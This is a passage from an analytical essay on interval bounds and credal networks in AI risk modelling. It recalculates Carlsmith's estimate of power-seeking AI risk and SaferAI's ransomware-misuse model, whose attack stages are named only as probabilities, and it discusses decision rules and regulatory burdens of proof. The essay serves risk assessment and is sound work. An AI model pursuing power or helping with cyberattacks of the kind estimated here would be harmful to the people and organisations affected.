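A common compromise is a two-level simulation. An outer loop draws values for the unknown parameters, and an inner loop simulates the chance events for each draw. This separates uncertainty about the parameters from chance in the output, but the outer loop still needs a probability distribution for every unknown parameter. Ferson and Ginzburg's approach would replace the outer loop with intervals, which gives a range of possible distributions for the outcome.

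A Bayesian can reply that probability measures belief as well as variation. Someone who has no reason to think that six estimates are wrong in the same direction should consider it unlikely that all six are far too low. Bounds leave out this judgement. They also leave out an expert's best guess, since a value at the edge of the range counts as much as one in the middle. If a common cause could make all the estimates wrong together, a Bayesian would add that cause to the model.

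This reply is good when the analyst has reasons to treat the errors as unrelated, but independence is often just the software's default. Experts usually give two or three numbers per parameter and don't say how their errors are related, so the analyst has to choose both the shape of each distribution and the dependence between them. The simulated range then reflects those choices as well as the experts' knowledge.

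### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example of a chain with exact inputs. It estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 as the product of six conditional probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05.

The steps run from whether the relevant systems become feasible to whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the inputs can produce that increase. If each probability could be up to ten percentage points lower or higher, with the last one capped at 1, the product would lie in [0.016, 0.127].

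Froolow (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, replaced the single numbers in this model with distributions based on a survey and ran a simulation. Froolow argues that single numbers hide how much of the probability belongs to worlds where the risk is low. This is correct about the typical draw, but when the draws are independent, adding uncertainty leaves the average risk unchanged, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The added uncertainty lowers the median instead. For example, if each of six steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances, the average product is 0.016, but the median is only 0.0007.

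Drawing each step's probability separately also combines answers from different respondents. Suppose one person gives 0.9 for all six steps and another gives 0.1 for all six. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives an average risk of 0.016. Choosing one person at random and using all of that person's answers gives 0.27, 17 times as much.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

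The research organisation SaferAI published nine much more detailed models in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected annual loss from attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

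The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every included step does. Each step's probability is conditional on success in the previous one, so the steps need not be independent.

In the model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range, then estimated again after a discussion. They repeated this for several levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different security experts.

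Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how these answers become a distribution of risk.

1. For a probability, a program fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The expert's best guess is its peak, and the stated range determines its spread.
2. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the program fits a PERT distribution. This is a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. With a peak at m, its average is (a + 4m + b) / 6.
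3. A single Monte Carlo loop picks one expert at random, with equal chances, draws every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss.

Using one expert at a time preserves links between that expert's answers that mixing experts at each step would lose. If one expert thinks attackers are generally more capable, that expert's higher estimates all enter the same calculation. But after choosing an expert, the program draws the parameters independently, so it leaves out the possibility that the expert is too optimistic about several steps for the same reason.

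Equal sampling also makes the reported range depend on the size of the panel. With nine experts, each supplies 11% of the draws, so one expert with extreme views can determine an end of the central 90% range. If all 43 experts SaferAI invited had taken part, each would have supplied 2.3% of the draws, and one expert with extreme views would have affected the range much less.

The simulation has no inner loop for chance events, so its output shows only uncertainty about the average annual loss. A 5% chance that this average exceeds $1 billion is different from a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the second kind of figure. They also warn that rare, very costly attacks could account for much of the expected harm, and that such tail risks are hard to estimate by intuition.

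A network can include a "leak" term, a small probability that an outcome happens through a cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues set all leaks to zero for simplicity, so their model excludes routes that nobody thought of. If the modelled route to a successful attack had a probability of 0.004, an independent leak of 0.01 would raise the total to about 0.014. The omission therefore matters most when the modelled probability is low, which is also when the model appears most reassuring.

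### What the simulations showed about uncertainty

In almost all of the nine models, the distribution of expected loss widened as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues fixed each of the four factors in turn and measured how much the distribution changed. They found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty.

The uncertainty also depended on who gave the estimates. In the ransomware model, the human experts' distributions had heavier tails at higher levels of AI ability, as one would expect for systems that did not yet exist. The simulated experts' distributions did not. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the estimated increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

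The human ranges were not equally informative either. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. The correlation between distance from the group and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that the experts interpreted "lowest plausible value" differently, though it doesn't show which of them were right.

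Assumptions about the width of ranges changed the direction of some results. Two of the nine models implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that unreliable AI tools would slow attackers down. They also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the model without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so a change in how the experts expressed uncertainty looked like a reduction in risk.

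A review experiment illustrates how easily ranges can move. Murray and colleagues changed three estimates in the ransomware model and warned a reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For one step, they had changed the range from 0.2–0.9 to 0.6–0.95 and the best guess from 0.5 to 0.85. The reviewer suggested a range of 0.4–0.8 with a best guess of 0.6. That best guess was still above the original, possibly because the false number had influenced the reviewer.

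### Berkeley's single distribution

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related proposal in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They criticise AI companies for defining dangerous capabilities with strict yes/no cut-offs and vague words such as "meaningful". They recommend that analysts use Bayesian networks to combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and update the networks as evidence arrives.

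Their method reduces the opinions of several experts to one probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. Suppose one expert is sure that a probability is 0.2 and another that it is 0.6. With equal weights, the combined distribution gives each value a chance of one half. Two experts who both think that 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely would produce the same distribution. In the first case, at least one expert is wrong, and finding out why they disagree could be very useful. In the second, they agree and need more data. An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't distinguish the two cases either, so an analyst should keep the individual answers with either method.

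The proposal can represent how firm an opinion is by counting an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations, with more for a more confident expert. An estimate of 0.4 worth ten observations falls to 0.2 after ten real trials without an incident. The same estimate worth 100 observations falls only to 0.36. This gives confident estimates more weight, which is a problem because SaferAI's panel showed how much experts differ in the way they express confidence.

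Jackson and colleagues argue that distributions avoid the false precision of single numbers, but acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable and that experts frequently disagree about how severe the threats are. The choice of distribution has the most influence under these conditions. They compare Bayesian networks with high/medium/low labels, fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation, but do not consider intervals. They say Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, although SaferAI's simulations rely largely on expert judgement.

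### The ransomware model recalculated

SaferAI published enough detail about the ransomware model to recalculate it with bounds. The inputs below describe attackers who have full use of the best AI of October 2025. These inputs come from the simulated experts, because the published tables include a full set of their ranges and results. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the pooled draws.

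| Step in the attack | Range | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.18 to 0.93 | 5.3 |
| Running malicious code | 0.10 to 0.92 | 9.3 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.18 to 0.95 | 5.2 |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 0.71 to 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Moving to other machines | 0.45 to 0.86 | 1.9 |
| Collecting data | 0.75 to 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 0.81 to 0.97 | 1.2 |
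| Sending the data out | 0.73 to 0.97 | 1.3 |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 0.69 to 0.93 | 1.4 |

Two preparatory steps have a probability of exactly 1. Multiplying the nine unrounded lower ends together gives a lower bound of 0.00031 on the probability of success, and multiplying the nine unrounded upper ends gives an upper bound of 0.514.

The expected loss also depends on the number of attempted attacks and the damage from each successful one. Between 3.7 and 58 groups each make between 71 and 588 attempts a year. Recovery costs the victim between $0.28 million and $1.84 million. The probability that the victim pays a ransom is between 0.12 and 0.63, and the ransom is between $0.19 million and $1.14 million. Damage per successful attack is the recovery cost plus the probability of payment times the ransom, which gives a range of $0.30 million to $2.55 million.

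| Result | Published 5th to 95th percentile | Recalculated bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.0044 to 0.151 | 0.0003 to 0.51 |
| Upper end divided by lower end | 34 | about 1,660 |
| Expected annual loss | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $25,000 to $45 billion |
| Upper end divided by lower end | 199 | about 1.8 million |

The bounds on the loss run from $25,000 to $45 billion, a range too wide to be much use to any company or government. The upper bound is about 25 times the published 95th percentile, and the lower bound is less than 1/300 of the published 5th percentile.

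The two columns also show different kinds of range. The published range leaves out 10% of the simulated results by design. The recalculated range contains every result possible if each input lies within its own range, but those are 90% ranges, so an input could fall outside.

Some of the inputs already combine several extreme assumptions. In the version without AI, SaferAI estimated between 1 and 40 attacking groups and called these figures the 5th and 95th percentiles. The low figure assumes low values for three shares: larger groups, those that target companies of this size, and those that both steal and encrypt data. The high figure assumes high values for all three. Bounds are calculated this way, so if the shares are unrelated, the range probably covers more than 90% of the possibilities. Labelling its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles then makes the simulation's input wider than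 intended.

### What drives the gap

Independent draws explain nearly all of the difference between the published ranges and the bounds. On a logarithmic scale, the width of a range is the logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, and these widths add when an analyst multiplies bounds. For the nine steps, the widths total 7.4 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to the ratio of about 1,660.

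If the errors are independent and their logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the width of the result on the log scale is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. For the nine steps, this is 3.3, or a ratio of 28, compared with the published 34. Applying the same rule to the expected loss, with damage per attack as a single factor, gives a ratio of about 194, compared with the published 199. The simulation's output is therefore almost what complete independence would produce. Choosing one simulated expert at a time seems to have added little dependence, which fits SaferAI's finding that the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones.

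Independence is hard to justify for this model because SaferAI's explanations for several steps rely on the same uncertain facts about smaller companies. To estimate the chances of running malicious code, finding valuable systems and moving between machines, SaferAI uses a rough figure that about half of companies have advanced monitoring. It also assumes that few of these companies have enough security staff to respond to alerts. If smaller companies are better defended than this, all three estimates are too high.

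Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning every step on the AI's benchmark results helps to capture dependence between the steps. This accounts for dependence that comes from the AI's ability, but uncertainty about the defenders remains the same at every level of ability.

Moderate dependence between the steps would have a large effect. The three steps with the widest ranges are getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, and a well-run security team would make all three harder. If these three move together and the other six stay at their most likely values, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the probability of success are 0.0011 and 0.29. The upper end is nearly twice the published one, even though this calculation ignores uncertainty about the other six steps.

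The four main factors may also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers, and that their method doesn't measure this relationship. Positive dependence of this kind raises both the average loss and the upper end of the range.

The bounds are too wide, because they include combinations of values that existing records make very unlikely. In the version without AI, the upper ends imply that one kind of group carries out about 8,500 successful attacks and collects $3.4 billion in ransom a year. That ransom total is about four times the $813 million that victims of all ransomware groups worldwide paid in 2024, according to figures that Murray and colleagues cite.

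An analyst can add such records as constraints, though some narrow the bounds much more than others. Limiting ransom payments to $813 million lowers the upper bound on the loss without AI only from $16.2 billion to $13.6 billion, because most of the loss is recovery costs. Limiting the number of attacks would lower it further. One of SaferAI's sources counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year. If other evidence showed that at most a tenth of them were attacks of this type, the upper bound would fall to $1.9 billion.

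Narrowing the widest input also tightens the bounds. If researchers established that malicious code runs successfully 61% of the time, the most likely value in the published table, the bounds on the probability of success would be [0.0019, 0.34]. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower would fall from about 1,660 to about 180.

The choice of method affects which research looks most useful. In SaferAI's analysis, the four main factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty. When the model is recalculated with bounds, the probability of success accounts for about half of the total width on a logarithmic scale, because the widths of its nine steps add up instead of partly cancelling. An analyst who trusts the simulation might spend as much on counting attackers as on studying the steps of an attack, while one who suspects that the estimates for the steps share an error would study defences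 first.

### SaferAI's reason for not using a credal network

Neither SaferAI's models nor Berkeley's proposal uses a credal network, though SaferAI did consider them. Murray and colleagues write that credal networks and similar methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly and separate chance from lack of knowledge, but they object that "inference and model comparison can be computationally demanding".

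The objection to inference is weak for the ransomware model. All of the model's steps must succeed, and increasing any factor increases the loss, so the two-run shortcut gives exact bounds. By comparison, the published percentiles came from 100,000 simulated draws. Some of the other models may include exclusive choices between techniques. The shortcut does not cover these choices if their probabilities are uncertain, but optimising over a few options is still easy.

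Both groups hope to see larger networks, which analysts would update on test results and incident reports. Computation would be a better reason in those networks.

Comparing models is already difficult, though not mainly for computational reasons. SaferAI's main question is how much AI increases the risk. The probability that a ransomware attack succeeds is bounded by [0.0011, 0.43] without AI and [0.0003, 0.51] with AI. These intervals overlap almost completely, so they do not show whether AI helps attackers at all. If each probability could take any value in its interval regardless of the other, AI could do anything from reducing the chance of success to less than a thousandth of its original value to multiplying it by more than 400.

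Much of this width arises only because the calculation treats the versions with and without AI as unrelated. Many unknowns, such as the quality of a company's backups, are the same in both, so they should largely cancel in the comparison. SaferAI did not ask how AI would change steps whose probability was already at least 0.85, which covers four of the nine. If AI leaves those four unchanged, they cancel completely, but separate intervals for the other five still allow anything from a 500-fold reduction to a 170-fold increase.

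A better approach would be to ask experts directly for an interval on the change. If, for illustration, AI multiplies the probability of each of the five remaining steps by between 1 and 1.2, it multiplies the overall probability of success by between 1 and 2.5. This calculation doesn't depend on how likely the attack was to succeed without AI, as long as no step's probability exceeds 1. An analyst could therefore give useful bounds on the effect of AI even if the bounds on the loss itself remained very wide.

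## Decisions and risk thresholds when the risk is an interval

Someone with an exact probability for each outcome can choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. A credal set gives each option a range of expected values instead. When these ranges overlap, the choice also depends on a decision rule.

### Four decision rules

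Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy the model in the four-node example or hold it back. Deployment is worth 1 in some unit, serious harm costs 50, and holding the model back is worth 0. If the probability of serious harm is p, the expected value of deployment is

1 − 50p,

which is zero at p = 0.02. The initial bounds on harm, [0.001, 0.048], lie on both sides of this break-even point, so the expected value of deployment is between −1.4 and 0.95.

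| Rule | Options it keeps | Can several remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | the option with the highest worst-case expected value | only in a tie |
| Interval dominance | every option whose highest expected value is at least as high as the lowest expected value of each other option | yes |
| Maximality | every option that no single alternative beats under all distributions | yes |
| E-admissibility | every option that is best under at least one distribution | yes |

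Under maximin, the developer holds the model back, because the worst expected value is −1.4 for deploying it and 0 for holding it back. The other three rules allow either choice.

Taking midpoints gives a single answer, but that answer depends on whether the analyst takes them before or after computing the bounds. The midpoints of the inputs give a risk of 0.0125, so deployment is worth 0.375. The midpoint of the final bounds is 0.0245, so deployment is worth −0.225.

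*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares decision rules using six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
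| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality, maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Bet 1 has a higher expected payoff than bet 6 under every allowed probability, but interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected payoff overlap. Bet 5 is never the best choice, because bet 2 beats it when heads is unlikely and bet 3 beats it otherwise. Maximality still keeps bet 5, since neither of those bets beats it under every allowed probability. Someone who picks bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 expects 2.4 whatever the coin's bias, which is more than bet 5 pays. E-admissibility never keeps an option that such a mixture beats under every distribution, which Troffaes counts as an advantage.

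With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, so the choice between them matters only if the developer has a third. Suppose a limited release is worth 0.45 and halves the probability of harm, for an expected value of 0.45 − 25p. Full deployment is better than the limited release if p is below 0.022, and holding back is better if p is above 0.018. The limited release is therefore never best, so E-admissibility excludes it, while maximality keeps all three. Tossing a fair coin between full deployment and holding back would be worth slightly more than the limited release, at 0.5 − 25p. But few developers would make the decision that way, and some would reasonably want to keep a compromise available.

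Interval dominance is the easiest of the last three rules to apply, because it needs only the two bounds for each option. Ten options require 20 calculations, compared with 90 for maximality, which compares every pair in both directions. Interval dominance never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so it can serve as a first filter. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to language models. The system gives a single answer if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other candidate, and otherwise presents all the candidates that are not dominated.

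### Evidence that settles the choice

A clean evaluation changes the bounds on harm to [0.00014, 0.0313]. The upper bound is still above 0.02, so the result does not settle the decision. Suppose a further study narrows the probability that safeguards fail from [0.1, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.2]. The upper bound on harm is then

0.391 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0157.

Deployment is now worth at least 0.22 under every distribution, and all four rules favour it. The study would not have been enough without the evaluation, because the upper bound would have been 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. A second clean result from an independent test could replace the study, since it would lower the upper bound to 0.017.

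*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that an evaluation's value depends on the decision rule. A developer who uses the midpoints of the inputs would deploy the model after a clean result and hold it back after a flag. This raises the expected value from 0.375 to 0.435, so the evaluation is worth up to 0.06. Under maximin, the evaluation alone is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back after either result. The other three rules don't give the evaluation a single value unless the developer also decides how to choose among the remaining options.

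The conclusion also depends on the loss assigned to serious harm, which the credal network does not cover. With an upper bound of 0.0157, deployment is better under every distribution only if that loss is less than about 64. With a loss of 100, the evidence would still be inconclusive.

### Firm comparisons under wide bounds

An analyst can sometimes be sure which of two options is safer without knowing how risky either one is. Suppose a free safety measure halves the probability of serious harm, whatever that probability is. The bounds are [0.001, 0.048] without the measure and [0.0005, 0.024] with it. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance keeps both options. But the risk is lower with the measure under every distribution, so maximality excludes deployment without it.

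The overlap is misleading because it comes from comparing the risk with the measure under one distribution to the risk without it under another. Maximality compares the two options under the same distribution, so uncertainty that affects both can cancel. The analyst therefore needs bounds on the difference in expected value, which here is 25p and ranges from 0.025 to 1.2. The measure is worth adopting under every distribution if it costs less than 0.025, but at a cost of 0.5 the answer depends on p.

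Even if we know only that a measure multiplies the risk by some number between 0.3 and 0.8, it is still better under every distribution. If the number could be 1.1, for example because users become careless when they know about the safeguard, we can no longer be sure that the measure is better. The same reasoning explains why we learn so little about the effect of AI from separate intervals for SaferAI's models with and without AI.

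An interval for a risk does not always determine which of two helpful measures is better. Suppose one measure halves the probability that safeguards fail, and another caps it at 0.15. If the original probability is 0.2, the first measure reduces it to 0.1 and the second to 0.15. If it is 0.4, the first reduces it to 0.2 and the second to 0.15. The first measure is better when the original probability is below 0.3, and the second is better when it is above 0.3, so the analyst needs to know more about the safeguards to choose between the measures.

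A firm comparison can therefore show which safeguard to adopt, but not whether to deploy the model. The halved risk still has an upper bound of 0.024, which is above the break-even point.

### When an interval straddles a threshold

Regulators face the same difficulty when they set a limit on risk. Suppose a model's probability of serious harm must not exceed 0.02. An exact estimate either exceeds this limit or doesn't, but the interval [0.001, 0.048] includes values both above and below it.

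The regulator must specify whether the limit applies to the upper or the lower bound of the risk. If deployment requires an upper bound below the limit, the developer bears the burden of proof, because unresolved uncertainty keeps the model off the market. The burden shifts to the regulator if it may intervene only when the lower bound is above the limit. The table applies both rules to the example.

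| Evidence | Bounds on harm | Upper bound must be below 0.02 | Lower bound must be above 0.02 to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0.001, 0.048] | blocked | allowed |
| Flag | [0.0018, 0.0745] | blocked | allowed |
| Clean evaluation | [0.00014, 0.0313] | blocked | allowed |
| Clean evaluation and better data on safeguards | [0.00014, 0.0157] | allowed | allowed |

The upper-bound rule leads to the same decisions as maximin. The lower-bound rule matches maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible expected value. Under the lower-bound rule, the regulator could not block the model even after proving it was capable, because the lower bound would rise only to 1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. When intervals are this wide, the burden of proof affects the outcome more than the exact limit does.

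The choice of rule also affects developers' incentives. If decisions depend on the upper bound, developers benefit from collecting evidence that lowers it, but also from understating their uncertainty. If decisions depend on the lower bound, they benefit from leaving dangerous capabilities untested. A regulator who uses the upper bound should therefore specify how to calculate it. Otherwise, a developer could lower it by choosing a smaller s in the imprecise Dirichlet model, or by assuming that safeguards fail independently of capability.

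The regulator must also decide what to do while the interval straddles the limit. It could block deployment until the developer produces specified evidence, such as a second independent evaluation, or it could allow a limited release with monitoring. The better choice depends partly on why the interval is wide. Delay is useful if nobody has tested the safeguards yet, but less so if the main uncertainty is about what attackers will do after the release.

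An interval for risk can be compared with a threshold only if the threshold is a probability, but Jackson and colleagues found that AI companies' thresholds for cyber risk generally do not include explicit probabilities. Some include other numbers. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and one of the thresholds set by Magic, another AI developer, is a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. To compare these figures with an interval, a company would also have to state the highest probability of such an event it would accept, and over what period.

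### Requirements that a regulator can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses credal sets to study when a regulator can enforce a requirement through test results alone. In its scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps the developer's price at a level that depends on the test results. The aim is that developers of non-compliant models cannot expect to recover the fee with any licence, while every developer of a compliant model can expect a profit with at least one.

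They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. The set must be convex because a developer can switch at random between models. If two bad models each fail to recover the fee on average, a random mixture of them will fail too. If a requirement counts that mixture as compliant, no menu can admit it and also keep out both bad models.

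Checklists often let a developer pass by randomizing between models that each fail. Suppose a service must be more than 90% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model scores 99% for the first group and 85% for the second, and another has these scores reversed. Both fail, but a service that picks one of them at random for each query scores 92% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator could treat every mixture of failing models as failing, although this would exclude some compliant developers, or replace the checklist with a weighted average. A limit on a single average, such as the overall rate of harm, does not have this problem.

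The scheme puts the burden of proof on developers, because its tests start from the assumption that a model is non-compliant. In an experiment with image classifiers, the fee was 15 and the maximum return was 250. A classifier trained to rely less on misleading backgrounds reached the maximum, while one that relied on them did not recover the fee.

The credal set in this theorem describes what a rule forbids, not what anyone believes about a particular model. The basic result assumes that developers know how their models will perform and stay out of the market if they expect a loss. But in the four-node example, nobody knows whether the model is capable, and ordinary tests may never reveal a rare harm. A regulator would therefore still need a rule for intervals that straddle the limit.

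### Elga's two bets

Rules that allow several options can cause trouble when decisions come in a series. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues from such a case that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is [0.1, 0.8]. They learn that they will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
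- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. Someone with an exact probability will always accept at least one, because A is favourable when the probability of rain is below 0.6 and B is favourable when it is above 0.4. With the interval, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the person judges each bet separately, E-admissibility allows them to reject both and miss the certain $5. They only miss a sure gain, although philosophers often compare this with arguments about a sure loss.

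Elga considers several ways to repair the rules. Using the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, would rule out rejecting both bets, but it would impose the exact betting odds that intervals were meant to avoid. Another proposal narrows the interval to [0.6, 0.8] after the person rejects A, so that B becomes attractive. But rejecting a bet provides no evidence about the weather. A third proposal requires people to choose a consistent sequence of actions. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from B whether or not they have already rejected A, so rationality cannot require them to choose differently about B in the two cases.

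Maximin avoids the problem if the person thinks ahead. After accepting A, they would also accept B, because both bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. After rejecting A, they would also reject B, whose worst expected value is −$7.50. The first decision is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but notes that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

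Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that this defence requires people to predict their own choices. Someone with an imprecise probability for rain might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, or might refuse on a whim, so they cannot be sure how they will respond to B. She thinks rules about plans and sequences handle this instability better, though they still face Elga's objections. Elga's position also has a drawback, because almost everyone's betting is unstable in this way and would count as irrational.

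Other philosophers deny that intervals have a problem to fix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit a person to reject both bets. They add that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

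Mahtani's objection is weaker for an institution than for a person. A regulator can publish its decision rule and commit to following it, which makes its later choices predictable. The two bets still show that an institution using intervals should assess linked decisions together. A government that reviews two programmes separately might reject both as too uncertain, even if each would cover the other's losses.

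### Whether maximin is too cautious

Critics of maximin usually object that it ignores everything except the worst case. In the deployment example, the decision would be the same if the bounds on harm were [0.047, 0.048] instead of [0.001, 0.048]. Deployment would have to be worth more than 2.4, instead of 1, for a developer using maximin to choose it. One more expert with an extreme opinion can also reverse the decision by raising an upper bound.

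A less extreme rule, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. Here the developer would deploy if it gave the worst case a weight below about 0.40. But no evidence determines the weight, and choosing one has the same effect as choosing an exact probability between 0.001 and 0.048. Minimax regret instead compares how much the developer could lose by making the wrong choice. That loss could be as much as 1.4 for deploying and 0.95 for holding back, so this rule also favours holding back.

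Caution reduces average performance less when the intervals are wide only where evidence is scarce. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a system whose credal sets grow when it has seen few similar cases, and applied a form of maximin to its largest losses. They report that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning, with only a small drop in average performance. However, the system learned from many past cases, which are not available for most inputs to an AI risk model.

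*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar rule on safety grounds. They argue that an AI agent's model of the world will always leave something out, so an agent that averages over its hypotheses can become confidently wrong. Their agent evaluates each action by its worst expected result across a set of models. In a simple test environment, it had lower worst-case regret (the largest shortfall from the best possible policy) than standard agents. This is encouraging, but the agent was designed to do well in the worst case, and the experiments covered only small problems in which the state never changes.

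Maximin does not always favour holding a model back. The example assumes that holding back has no risk, but it might leave defenders without a useful tool or let a less careful competitor take the market. If the expected loss from holding back could be anything from 0 to 2, its worst case would be −2, compared with −1.4 for deployment, so maximin would favour deployment.

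## Whether bounds report ignorance more honestly than a single number

A risk report can be honest in at least three senses. It can match the evidence, being no more definite than the analyst's knowledge. It can be checkable, so that the analyst could be shown to be wrong. And it can be clear, so that readers end up with roughly the belief the analyst meant to convey. Bounds have a good claim to the first kind of honesty but a much weaker claim to the second.

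### Matching the evidence

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, whatever is on the other sides.

A single number requires an assumption about the unseen sides. If stars are as common there as on the seen sides, the probability is 0.33. If each unseen side is as likely to have a star as not, it is 0.42. Laplace's rule gives 0.37. The evidence does not favour any of these assumptions over the others.

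Walley and Joyce's main argument for sets of probabilities is that beliefs should be only as definite as the evidence for them. They think someone with little evidence should decline to give an exact probability instead of picking one in the middle.

Bayesians such as the statistician Dennis Lindley held that probability can express any state of knowledge. On this view, an analyst who knows little should use a spread-out second-order distribution, which, unlike an interval, can also show that some values are more believable than others. If an expert hesitates between 0.2 and 0.25, a Bayesian can treat the hesitation as error in measuring an exact degree of belief, like the error in reading a thermometer.

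The Bayesian approach also simplifies the calculation for a single case. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) cites a proof by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen that an analyst processing one case in a network can ignore the uncertainty about each conditional probability and use its mean. If the probability that safeguards fail is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the probability that they fail on one model is 0.25.

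The mean is not enough to calculate joint probabilities when several cases depend on the same unknown. If two models share safeguards whose failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and their failures are independent once that rate is known, the probability that both fail is the average of 0.1² and 0.4², or 0.085. Squaring the mean rate of 0.25 gives 0.0625. A Bayesian can calculate the right answer from the full second-order distribution, but a reader can't calculate it from the mean alone.

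A harder problem for the Bayesian is that a distribution meant to express ignorance about some quantities can imply a definite opinion about others. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about two independent steps and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each. The product of the two probabilities then has a 33% chance of being below 0.1 and only a 0.5% chance of being above 0.9. If the analyst instead treated every value of the product as equally likely, both chances would be 10%. An analyst who used intervals would get [0, 1] for the product either way.

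Bounds therefore match the evidence better than a single number when the evidence only sets limits, as it does for the die. When an expert also has a best guess and good reasons for it, the analyst should report that guess alongside the bounds.

### Estimates of extinction risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using any such number to decide how to respond to the possibility of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

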